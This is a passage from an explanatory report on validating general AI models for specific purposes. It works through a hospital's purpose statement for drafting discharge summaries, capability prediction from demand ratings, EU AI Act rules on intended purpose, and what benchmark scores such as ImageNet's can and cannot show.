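To find a model's ability on one scale, the team ran the model on the questions and kept those that demanded no more on any other scale. They plotted its success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its average accuracy on the questions used was 62%. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. This stability is the method's main attraction, because an average depends on who picked the questions.

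The team trained a separate statistical model for each AI model to predict, from a question's ratings, the probability that the AI model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question, a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method based on the words used. The table shows the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over 15 AI models with more weight given to the more accurate ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

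| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings hold up best on unfamiliar material, which is what matters for an open-ended system. Still, 0.75 means the predictor ranks a failure above a success one time in four, and for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the figure was 0.71. The predictor was better at forecasting *how many* answers would be right, missing by about four percentage points on new benchmarks. This would help a manager planning for errors more than a doctor who wants to know which letters to check.

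Microsoft's web page *ADeLe*, published after the work appeared in *Nature*, gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. But GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 study correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate on those questions.

The study also covered only text, mostly questions whose answers a grader can mark, so it provides little evidence about retirement poems. It included few hard questions. The strongest models still answered a fair share of the level 5 questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues expect to need a second set of scales above level 5 as models improve.

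Researchers have since extended the approach in several directions:

- **Human difficulty:** *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to estimates of how many people in the world would succeed.
- **Software around the model:** *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the ability of a coding agent as the sum of a contribution from the language model and one from the software around it. This predicted results very well for new combinations of the two, which suggests that evidence about a model can carry over to a new system, at least within one kind of work.
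- **Tendencies:** Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add traits such as caution, where both too much and too little can cause failure. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a very timid model takes the first and a reckless one the last, though the middle option is worth most on average. Abilities and tendencies together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

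*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) is the follow-up closest to the ministry's problem. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains which abilities mattered most in their work. Having employees rate the demands of every task would have been impractical, so they rated only the relative importance of each ability. A high score therefore means that a system is strong in the abilities that matter most for the job, but not that it is strong enough to do the job. Prunty and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace a pilot, just as an aptitude test doesn't replace a probationary period.

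An assessor can also ask what purpose the predictor itself is adequate for. It looks promising for choosing which uses to pilot, and perhaps for sending hard questions to a person. Nobody has shown that it's adequate for deciding that a hospital can send out its letters without staff reading them first.

### Checking a model against published rules

Processors have at least as many uses as chatbots, but their makers validate them against a published manual that defines what each instruction does, rather than use by use. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a chip, are likewise checked against the definition of the programming language. When the mathematician Thomas Nicely found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions slightly wrong, everyone could agree that the chip was faulty without knowing why he needed the results.

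AI developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's instructions above the user's. Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. An assessor could test whether a model follows such a document across a wide range of requests, without listing anyone's purposes. This would be very useful to some customers, such as a bank that needs to know its chatbot will follow an instruction never to reveal account details, even when a user tries to override it.

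The comparison works where the rules are precise, as in the bank's case, but most of them aren't. A chip's manual is complete enough for programmers to work out what their programs will do, so they can take responsibility for the purpose themselves. No developer has such a manual for a chatbot. OpenAI asks its models to respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. This is sensible, since nobody can write a rule for every request, but it means two careful assessors can disagree about whether an answer complied. To apply a rule that the model should give accurate answers, an assessor also needs knowledge that the rule doesn't contain, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

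Khlaaf raises two further difficulties. First, engineers can prove things about ordinary software because its design determines what it does, but a learned model's design determines only how it learns. An assessor who has tested a thousand conversations therefore has much less reason to trust the next one than if the system were ordinary software. Second, a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. A driverless car may get into the correct lane before a turn, as required, but force another driver to brake hard.

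In NIST's terms, checking a model against its developer's rules is verification. Whether those rules suit the ministry is a separate question, and the same kind of question arises even for chips. Intel at first played down the division fault in its chips by estimating that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM assumed heavier use and estimated once in 24 days.

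### Claims that matter whatever the purpose

Before a model is widely available, society needs to know whether it could help a novice make a nerve agent. "It depends what you use it for" is a poor answer, because someone who wants to misuse the model won't keep to the developer's intended uses.

The standard of success also changes for some harmful abilities. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which the model succeeds may be enough to cause concern. This is the very weak reading of adequacy that Parker set aside. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that can't write malware on its own may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write some.

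Dobbe's point about whole systems applies here too, because a model that is harmless alone may become dangerous when someone connects it to a search engine or a laboratory database. An assessor who makes an inability claim (the claim that a system cannot cause, or help anyone cause, a specified serious harm) therefore has to specify which additions it covers. The claim still involves a purpose, because she has to name the harmful goal, but she can't narrow the context of use, because she can't choose the attacker's prompts, tools or patience. That makes the claim hard to establish, since each failed attempt to cause the harm rules out only one way of causing it.

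### What an assessor can sign

One product can support all of these claims, as long as nobody substitutes one claim for another. The figures in the statement about abilities below come from Llama-3.1-405B's results, and the other statements are invented.

| Subject of the claim | A statement she could sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment | "On these wards, where a doctor reviews every draft, patients are very likely to receive letters free of serious errors." | Other hospitals, and letters that nobody reviews |
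| General abilities | "The model's ability in natural science is 4.3, and forecasts of its success rate on new benchmarks missed by about four points." | Whether anyone will reach a goal with the model |
| Published rules | "In 5,000 test conversations of these kinds, the model kept to the bank's instruction in all but three." | Whether the instruction is the right one, and other kinds of conversation |
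| Serious harm | "With these tools and methods, our testers could not get the model to help novices do this." | Other harms, stronger methods, and whether the model is any use |

Demand ratings predict something about unfamiliar tasks, so knowledge about a model can transfer, but the predictions are too rough to replace testing in the place of use. This evidence counts against two stronger positions, which do conflict with each other. One holds that no evidence about a model is worth having apart from a deployment, and so rejects the demand ratings. The other rejects the aviation argument because it holds that high enough abilities make deployment tests unnecessary. The different claims can also support each other. For example, a hospital has less to test if it already knows that the model reliably follows its instructions.

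Only the statement about the wards validates the product for its users, because it alone is about people reaching their goal in a context of use. The ministry can make a similar statement, even though its staff use the chatbot for anything. Its stated purpose might be that at least 95% of the requests staff send in a typical three months get an answer nobody has to redo, with separate, stricter figures for legal and medical questions. The assessor can test that if she can find out what the staff ask. If the ministry can't say what would count as success, she can still report on abilities, rules and serious harms, but she shouldn't certify the chatbot as "validated for general use".

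## Writing a purpose statement that can be tested

Suppose a hospital has bought a general model that its supplier sells as "an assistant for clinicians". The hospital will use it only to draft discharge letters from the notes clinicians write throughout a patient's stay. A doctor will review each draft before signing it. The hospital will accept serious errors in at most 1 in 1,000 drafts, counted before the review.

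A purpose statement is the written specification of the purpose and context of use that a validation is about. "An assistant for clinicians" is too vague to test because an assessor can't tell from it which requests to collect or what a good answer would be. Engineers in other fields already write similar documents, and a hospital can borrow from them.

### Operating conditions and context of use

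Makers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm, so the maker writes down which roads and weather the design covers. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case should describe the domain in which the system is expected to operate. They also point out that this description depends on people's understanding of what varies, so it can leave out conditions that nobody thought of.

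Khlaaf adapts the idea to general AI models, with five categories of operating conditions:

- the field of application, such as health, law or finance
- the users and everyone else involved, including the people whose data the system processes
- the "vector", or the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
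- the assets that an organisation wants to protect, such as data and money

An assessor works through combinations of these five categories and asks what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's entries combines health, training data and race. If developers trained a skin cancer classifier on too few images of darker skin, it may classify a cancer as benign. The categories are good for finding hazards, but none covers success, so an assessor could fill in all five for the hospital and still not know what a good summary is.

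Medical modelling has a form of purpose statement that starts from the question someone wants to answer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the ASME V&V 40 standard for judging physics-based computer models of medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied its main concepts to AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. It was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026).

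Under this guidance, a company writes down the question and then the context of use, which consists of the model's role and scope. The role is what the company will do with the model's output, and the scope includes whether it will also use other evidence. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. In another, a model checks images of vials for the right fill level, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would be serious in both cases, but the FDA rates the model risk as high in the first and medium in the second because the staff's measurements reduce the model's influence.

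The last of the FDA's seven steps is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use, which is close to Parker's definition. The guidance doesn't cover discharge summaries. Its examples are also easier than the hospital's case because each has a question with a right answer, while the hospital has to define success for itself.

### Tightening the statement one field at a time

The task is to draft discharge summaries from clinicians' notes. This rules out suggesting diagnoses and answering questions about medicines, which an "assistant" might well do. It doesn't settle whether the model may add to the notes, for example by proposing a blood test to monitor a new heart drug when the notes mention the drug but no test. The hospital decides that a draft may contain only what the notes support, under five headings: diagnosis, treatment, medicines, allergies and follow-up.

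Success is harder to define. The hospital calls an error serious if it could cause death or lasting harm if uncorrected. (This roughly follows Khlaaf's severity scale, whose mildest category is for errors without long-term harm.) People will disagree about what could happen, so the statement also lists examples that have already been classified. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner or a missing penicillin allergy counts as serious, but a misspelt street name doesn't.

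Assessors also need something to compare the draft with, and the hospital chooses the notes, because the system's task is to draft from them. If a nurse entered the wrong dose and the draft repeats it, the hospital doesn't count this against the system, but it does if two notes give different doses and the draft picks one without a warning. A draft that pasted in all forty pages of notes could be free of serious errors and still save no time, so the hospital also requires that doctors be able to check, edit and sign at least 90% of drafts within ten minutes.

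The minimum acceptable rate is 999 drafts in 1,000 without a serious error. A draft with three serious errors counts once. The hospital counts these drafts before doctors review them because it doesn't know how many errors the doctors catch. If the system drafts 20,000 summaries a year, up to 20 can have serious errors. If doctors caught nine in ten of those, two would get through, and if they caught half, ten would.

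The users are ward doctors who have had an hour's training. This field should also name the groups of patients, because an acceptable overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 5% of patients spoke to staff through an interpreter, and serious errors occur in 1 in 100 of their drafts but only 1 in 2,000 of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.975 per 1,000, which meets the limit, but the rate for patients with interpreters is ten times the limit. The hospital therefore applies the limit separately to each group it names.

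Next, the statement identifies the exact system by the model's version, the text of its instructions, its settings and the records it can open. If a supplier offers only "the latest version", the hospital can't complete this field, because next month's version may be a different model. The circumstances are the adult medical and surgical wards, with typed notes in English, at any hour. Nights are included because people probably make the most mistakes then, when one doctor may cover several wards.

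"A doctor reviews each draft" doesn't specify which doctor checks the draft or what they check. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a person who oversees an AI system, taken from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, including correcting errors, taking responsibility for the result and slowing things down. A doctor who glances at a draft and signs it takes responsibility but corrects very little. So the purpose statement requires a doctor who treated the patient to compare the medicines, allergies and follow-up in the draft with the notes.

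Even this check is weaker than the one on the vials, because staff there measure the volume themselves instead of starting from the model's answer. At the permitted error rate, a doctor who signs 20 summaries a week would see a serious error only about once a year, and it's hard to stay alert for something that rare.

The excluded uses are children, maternity and psychiatric patients, transfers to other hospitals, and any draft that goes out without review. Staff have to be able to recognise an exclusion before they use the system. An exclusion for "patients whose notes contain mistakes" fails this test, because nobody knows in advance which patients those are, and a supplier could use it afterwards to dismiss almost any failure. (Getting staff to respect the exclusions is a separate problem.)

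The statement is valid for a year, or until someone changes the model, its instructions or the hospital's note templates. The FDA warns that a model's performance may change when new inputs differ from its training data, and a new template could cause such a change immediately.

The last field records the consequences of error, which justify the limit. A reader who thinks the hospital has underestimated them can then object to the number. The FDA asks companies to judge how bad a wrong decision would be without considering the model's role in it, so a company can't make the stakes look smaller by pointing to its safeguards. Khlaaf's scale ranks consequential errors that affect many people above those that affect a few. This matters for software because one fault can repeat. Each letter concerns only one patient, but a system that wrote "milligram" for every "microgram" could harm dozens of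 patients in a week.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft discharge summaries under five headings, using only the clinicians' notes |
| Success | No serious error, judged against the notes and a list of decided cases; at least 90% of drafts ready to sign within ten minutes |
| Minimum acceptable rate | A serious error in at most 1 in 1,000 drafts before review, overall and for each named group of patients |
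| Users | Ward doctors with an hour's training |
| Exact system | Named model version, instructions and settings; access to the patient's notes and nothing else |
| Circumstances | Adult medical and surgical wards of this hospital; typed notes in English; any hour |
| Who checks the output | A doctor who treated the patient compares medicines, allergies and follow-up with the notes, then signs |
| Excluded uses | Children, maternity, psychiatry, transfers to other hospitals, and drafts that nobody reviews |
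| Period of validity | One year, or until the model, the instructions or the note templates change |
| Consequences of error | Overdose, allergic reaction or missed follow-up; a repeated fault could harm many patients |

### Whether two assessors would agree

A simple way to test the statement is to give two assessors the same records of use, each containing the request, the notes, the draft and the signed letter. They separately decide whether each use falls within the statement and whether it succeeded. Where they disagree, the wording is probably too loose. For example, if only one assessor thinks the statement covers a 17-year-old on an adult ward, the hospital should specify that "adult" means 18 or over on the day of discharge. The hospital also has to decide whether "drafting" includes shortening a finished letter for the family at a doctor's request.

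The percentage of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading. If serious errors are as rare as the hospital hopes, two assessors who approve every draft without checking it will always agree and will nearly always be right. The test set should therefore include drafts in which a colleague has planted errors, and many borderline cases.

Disagreement between assessors also has to be rare compared with the limit. The hospital's limit allows ten drafts with serious errors in 10,000. If the assessors disagree about 1 draft in 100, 100 of those drafts are disputed, and whether the system passes depends on whose judgments are used. If the hospital can't get disagreement well below 1 in 1,000, it can't check the limit, however many drafts it collects. To reduce disagreement, it can add decided cases or restrict "serious" to errors that are easier to recognise, such as a wrong dose of a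 drug on a fixed list.

An assessor can't check some fields of a purpose statement from a transcript. For example, a doctor's signature on the letter doesn't show that she opened the notes. The hospital can have the software record which notes she opened and for how long, which is imperfect evidence that she read them. If the hospital has no evidence of whether a condition was met, an assessor can't tell whether the statement covers a given letter.

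### Too wide and too narrow

If the hospital had written the broader purpose "drafts documents for clinical staff", a good record on discharge summaries would support only part of the claim. Referral letters, consent forms and replies to complaints would each need their own tests, and because the purpose sets no limit on the kinds of document, no amount of testing could support the whole claim.

A broad purpose statement can sometimes be tested, since the ministry's three months of chatbot requests are a definite set to sample from. But a claim about the whole set gives little assurance about how the system handles a kind of request that makes up one in ten thousand of them.

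The opposite mistake is to add conditions to the statement until the system is sure to pass. Suppose the hospital discharges 30,000 patients a year and its statement covers 20,000 of them. A supplier might prefer to vouch only for patients under 70 who came in for a planned hip replacement, perhaps 300 people. That claim could be true and well tested but would cover only 1% of discharges. Doctors would still see the same button on the screen for all other patients, and many would press it.

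The hospital can easily check for this by counting how many of last month's discharges the statement covers. If the share is low, it can widen the circumstances in the statement and test more, or restrict the button to the patients covered. If it later wants the system to write referral letters too, it should write a second statement, which can reuse the fields on users and on the exact system but needs its own definition of success.

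### Who fixes the purpose in law

The hospital can write any purpose statement it likes for its own validation, but under the EU's AI Act, the provider's purpose is the one that counts. A provider is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July, did not change this definition.

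Sales materials are evidence of what a provider intends its system to do. If the provider states in the manual that a doctor must check every draft note, but promises in the brochure that doctors will "never reread the notes again", it has specified two different purposes.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is close to the philosophers' standard. But Parker's definition works with any user's goal, so a hospital can ask whether a product is adequate for something its maker never considered. Under the Act, the provider chooses the purpose, so the 1994 worry about who decides what is acceptable applies here too.

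For high-risk systems, the Act requires much of what the ten fields contain. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Their instructions must give the expected accuracy, the circumstances that may affect it, the arrangements for human oversight and, when appropriate, the performance for particular groups. The risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so providers can't ignore a use just because they have excluded it.

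The Act doesn't settle whether 1 in 1,000 is the right threshold for a discharge summary. Harmonised standards, which providers can follow to be presumed compliant, may eventually help. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

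The Act also uses "validation data" to mean data that developers use both to tune a system and to evaluate it. It calls the data for an independent check "testing data". So when a supplier reports a good result on validation data, the buyer should ask whether the supplier tuned the system on the same data.

### Systems sold for every purpose

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. Medical devices are on the list of products, so the status of the discharge summary system depends partly on whether medical device law covers it. The second is if the system's use is on the list of sensitive uses in an annex to the Act.

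Lawyers used to disagree about what "intended purpose" meant for general purpose systems. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports both sides. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thought providers could argue that allowing a use is different from intending it. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policies permit a high-risk use has accepted it as part of the system's function. Some providers responded by banning high-risk uses in their licence terms.

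The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mostly side with regulators. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A prohibition in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the prohibited use. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

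This seems like the right approach because it gives providers a reason to be specific. A provider that offers "an assistant for clinicians" for any use on the ward would have to meet the high-risk requirements if any use it hasn't excluded is high-risk. To avoid those requirements, it must state clearly in all its materials what the product is not for, which an assessor also needs to know.

A check on the vials lowers the model risk in the FDA's scheme, but human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the EU's draft guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because it doesn't change the system's purpose or area of use. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, and a supplier can't avoid those duties by adding "a doctor reviews each draft" to the purpose statement. The review still affects how many errors reach patients.

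Some parts of the law depend on a system's possible consequences as well as its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but if a failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, the system counts as a safety component. The 2026 amendments similarly banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and whose provider hasn't built in reasonable safeguards.

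### When someone changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, even if they don't alter the software. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but must give the new one documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It has none of these obligations if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

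Suppose the hospital had licensed a general office assistant whose maker excludes medical uses in all its materials. If the hospital then used it for discharge summaries, and that use made the system high-risk, the hospital would probably become the provider. It would have to show compliance without any right to see the maker's test results, and its own purpose statement would be good evidence that it had changed the system's purpose.

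It's less clear whether this can happen by accident. CEE Legal Matters describes a company where one employee starts screening job applications with Microsoft's Copilot although the licence forbids it. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because management might not even know this was happening. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the rules also have to cope with systems that change frequently. A change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose.

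### Duties that depend on capability

The rules for general purpose AI models, by contrast, do not require anyone to name a purpose. A model falls under them if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Further duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which depends on whether their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission has wide discretion in making this comparison, and that the standard is meant to change as models improve.

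Changing a model therefore has different consequences from changing a purpose. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and even then its duties cover only the modification. A software firm that adapts a model slightly for discharge summaries would probably have no duties as a model provider, but if its product is high-risk, it would have all the duties of a system provider, including testing against thresholds that suit the purpose. The model's developer could meet all its own obligations without testing the model on discharge summaries.

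## What a benchmark score can and cannot show about a purpose

The hospital needs a system that makes a serious error in at most 1 in 1,000 draft discharge summaries. Suppose it sends its purpose statement to the supplier, who replies that the underlying model answers 92% of questions correctly on a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. That score may well be accurate, but the hospital still has to work out what it shows about errors in discharge summaries.

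Benchmarks used to be closer to what buyers need. In the 1960s, people ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which one to buy. By 1976 the US government was doing something similar with standard sets of mock programs for jobs such as word processing, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, used benchmarks to check whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It had research groups work on the same problems and scored them on data they hadn't seen. Those scores show which method is ahead, but not whether a method is good enough to use on a hospital's wards.

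### From a score to a decision

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and ask what else has to be true before anyone can draw a conclusion from the reading. The reading itself is the empirical error, which is the average error on the test items:

R̂(f) = (1/|D_e|) · Σ_{(x_i, y_i) ∈ D_e} ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f is the model and |D_e| is the number of items in the test set D_e. Each item has an input x_i and a correct answer y_i, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that gets 80 of 1,000 items wrong has an empirical error of 0.08.

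Users care about questions that aren't on the test, so they want to know the expected error:

R(f) = E_{X,Y}[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

This is the average error over all the inputs X and answers Y that might come, if they follow some fixed but unknown distribution. Inferring the second quantity from the first requires some assumptions, and every further conclusion requires more. The table applies them to the supplier's score.

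| What the conclusion is about | What the supplier would be claiming | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | The model would get about 92% on new exam questions | The items are independent of the model (it didn't train on them, for example), come at random from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Other benchmarks | It would do about as well on other medical tests | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
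| The task itself | It is this good at the medical task in question | The test captures the essentials of the task, the items cover its range, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| A decision | The hospital should let it draft discharge summaries | The decision rule reflects what the outcomes are worth, is fair to different groups, and has no bad wider effects compared with other rules |

(A fifth inference runs from the poor scores of many models to the conclusion that an outcome is inherently hard to predict, which holds only if the models were varied, the data plentiful and no important variable missing.)

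The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so weaker ones will sometimes do. But each conclusion builds on the ones above it, so one failed condition can undermine every conclusion below it. In the hospital's case, the first problem is in the third row. An exam question gives the relevant facts in a paragraph and asks for one answer, whereas a discharge summary requires the model to find the facts in forty pages of notes and leave nothing important out, which even a perfect exam score would not test. Researchers use statistical methods, such as the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues, to bridge gaps of this kind, but with the limited accuracy described earlier.

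The fourth row is a claim of adequacy for purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether people should use a decision rule, such as "use any model that scores above 90%", for a purpose A. By Parker's definition, the answer depends on the users, how they work and the circumstances, none of which the score describes. For example, energy companies use weather forecasts to arrange backup power. A benchmark may show which model forecasts wind best on average, but a company also needs to know how much more it loses by expecting too much wind than by expecting too little.

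The decision conditions don't match Parker's definition exactly. They cover fairness and wider effects, such as schools starting to teach to a standardised test, which count under Parker's definition only if someone has written them into the purpose. Some decisions need much less support than others. If the hospital uses the benchmark only to shortlist the three highest-scoring models to try on its own notes, a score may well be adequate for that purpose.

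### ImageNet's scores and rankings

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, illustrates the limits of even a carefully made benchmark. In its best-known contest, a program made five guesses about which of 1,000 classes each photograph belonged to, and was marked correct if any guess matched the label. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on image classification in general.

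Researchers had reused the same ImageNet test images for years and copied whatever scored well on them, so their models were no longer independent of the test. To see how much this mattered, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old images also corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, one would expect the gains to shrink on the new images, so Recht and colleagues concluded that those images were probably just slightly harder.

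Model rankings also held on quite different image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite one comparison of 16 models in which the ImageNet ranking carried over almost perfectly. The absolute scores did not carry over, and small distortions of an image could make them drop sharply.

The score may also be misleading. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. Under the five-guess rule, a program can get full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by naming the breed and then guessing "tiger" and "pirate", while another can fail by naming two closely related breeds and a street sign that is in the picture.

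An insurer that wants to sort photographs of damaged cars has a reason to start with the model that ranks higher on ImageNet. But the ranking does not justify expecting an error rate of 3.57%, since accuracy fell by more than ten points even when researchers were trying to reproduce the same test. A hospital with an error limit of 1 in 1,000 has even less margin, because a shift of one percentage point would be ten times that limit.

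A model's rank can also depend on which cases end up in the test set. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, researchers redrew the test set many times from the same data. For school grades, the top-ranked model changed in more than half of the redraws. The models all predicted poorly and scored close together, so their ranking partly reflected chance. The same may be true when a supplier's model leads a benchmark by half a point.

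### Benchmarks for general ability

People often treated ImageNet as a measure of something much larger than sorting photographs. Raji and colleagues objected to this in 2021, in a paper that takes its title from a children's book. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through its rooms until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. In their view, a benchmark for general vision or general language understanding also can't contain everything it is supposed to cover, and adding more tasks won't change that.

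Their other main example was GLUE, a set of tests that its makers presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. No theory of language linked the few tasks that remained to understanding. ImageNet's coverage was uneven too. One analysis found that 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

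Raji and colleagues also repeated a point that the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff made in 2012. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for a botanist classifying irises, but someone checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat might need 99% or more. An average over both tasks gives equal weight to a point gained on either, although the numbers have different meanings for the people who use them.

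This criticism dates from a time when language models were much weaker. Today's models can do a very wide range of tasks, and it would be odd to deny that they have some broad abilities. But a set of tasks collected for convenience still doesn't show how far an ability extends, or whether it extends to the notes on a particular ward. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks, and to study broader abilities with other methods, such as closely analyzing a system's errors.

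### How benchmark makers support their claims

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 papers that introduced a language model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded how each paper defined the benchmark's subject, chose its items, scored the answers and justified the conclusions.

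The results suggest that many benchmarks don't adequately support even the first step, which is inferring performance on new items of the same kind from a score. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Support for later steps looked weak too. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

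The choice of test items can make a score misleading. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success on them doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, does better on most of the review's criteria, and Bean and colleagues call it generally valid for its subject. But models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

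The percentages are rough. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, resolving the reviewers' disagreements would be unlikely to raise the 16% figure well above half.

### What a claim about reasoning needs

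A supplier may say that its model is strong at "reasoning" and hope the hospital will infer that it can write good discharge summaries. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that such a claim has no clear meaning until someone has said how reasoning relates to other abilities and tested those relations. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term "nomological network" for such a set of relations in 1955.

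Freiesleben considers two rival accounts. Under the first, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and causes the score. This is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. Under the second, the evidence only has to support each conclusion people draw from a score, as in the table of inferences above. Freiesleben thinks this works for narrow subjects such as weather forecasting but doesn't settle what "reasoning" is.

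Building a network takes four steps:

1. Researchers write down which tasks make up reasoning (continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, for instance) and how it should relate to other abilities. A well-supported theory of human abilities predicts that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben's example also assumes that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence.
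2. They build a benchmark for each task and check it, partly by seeing whether it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
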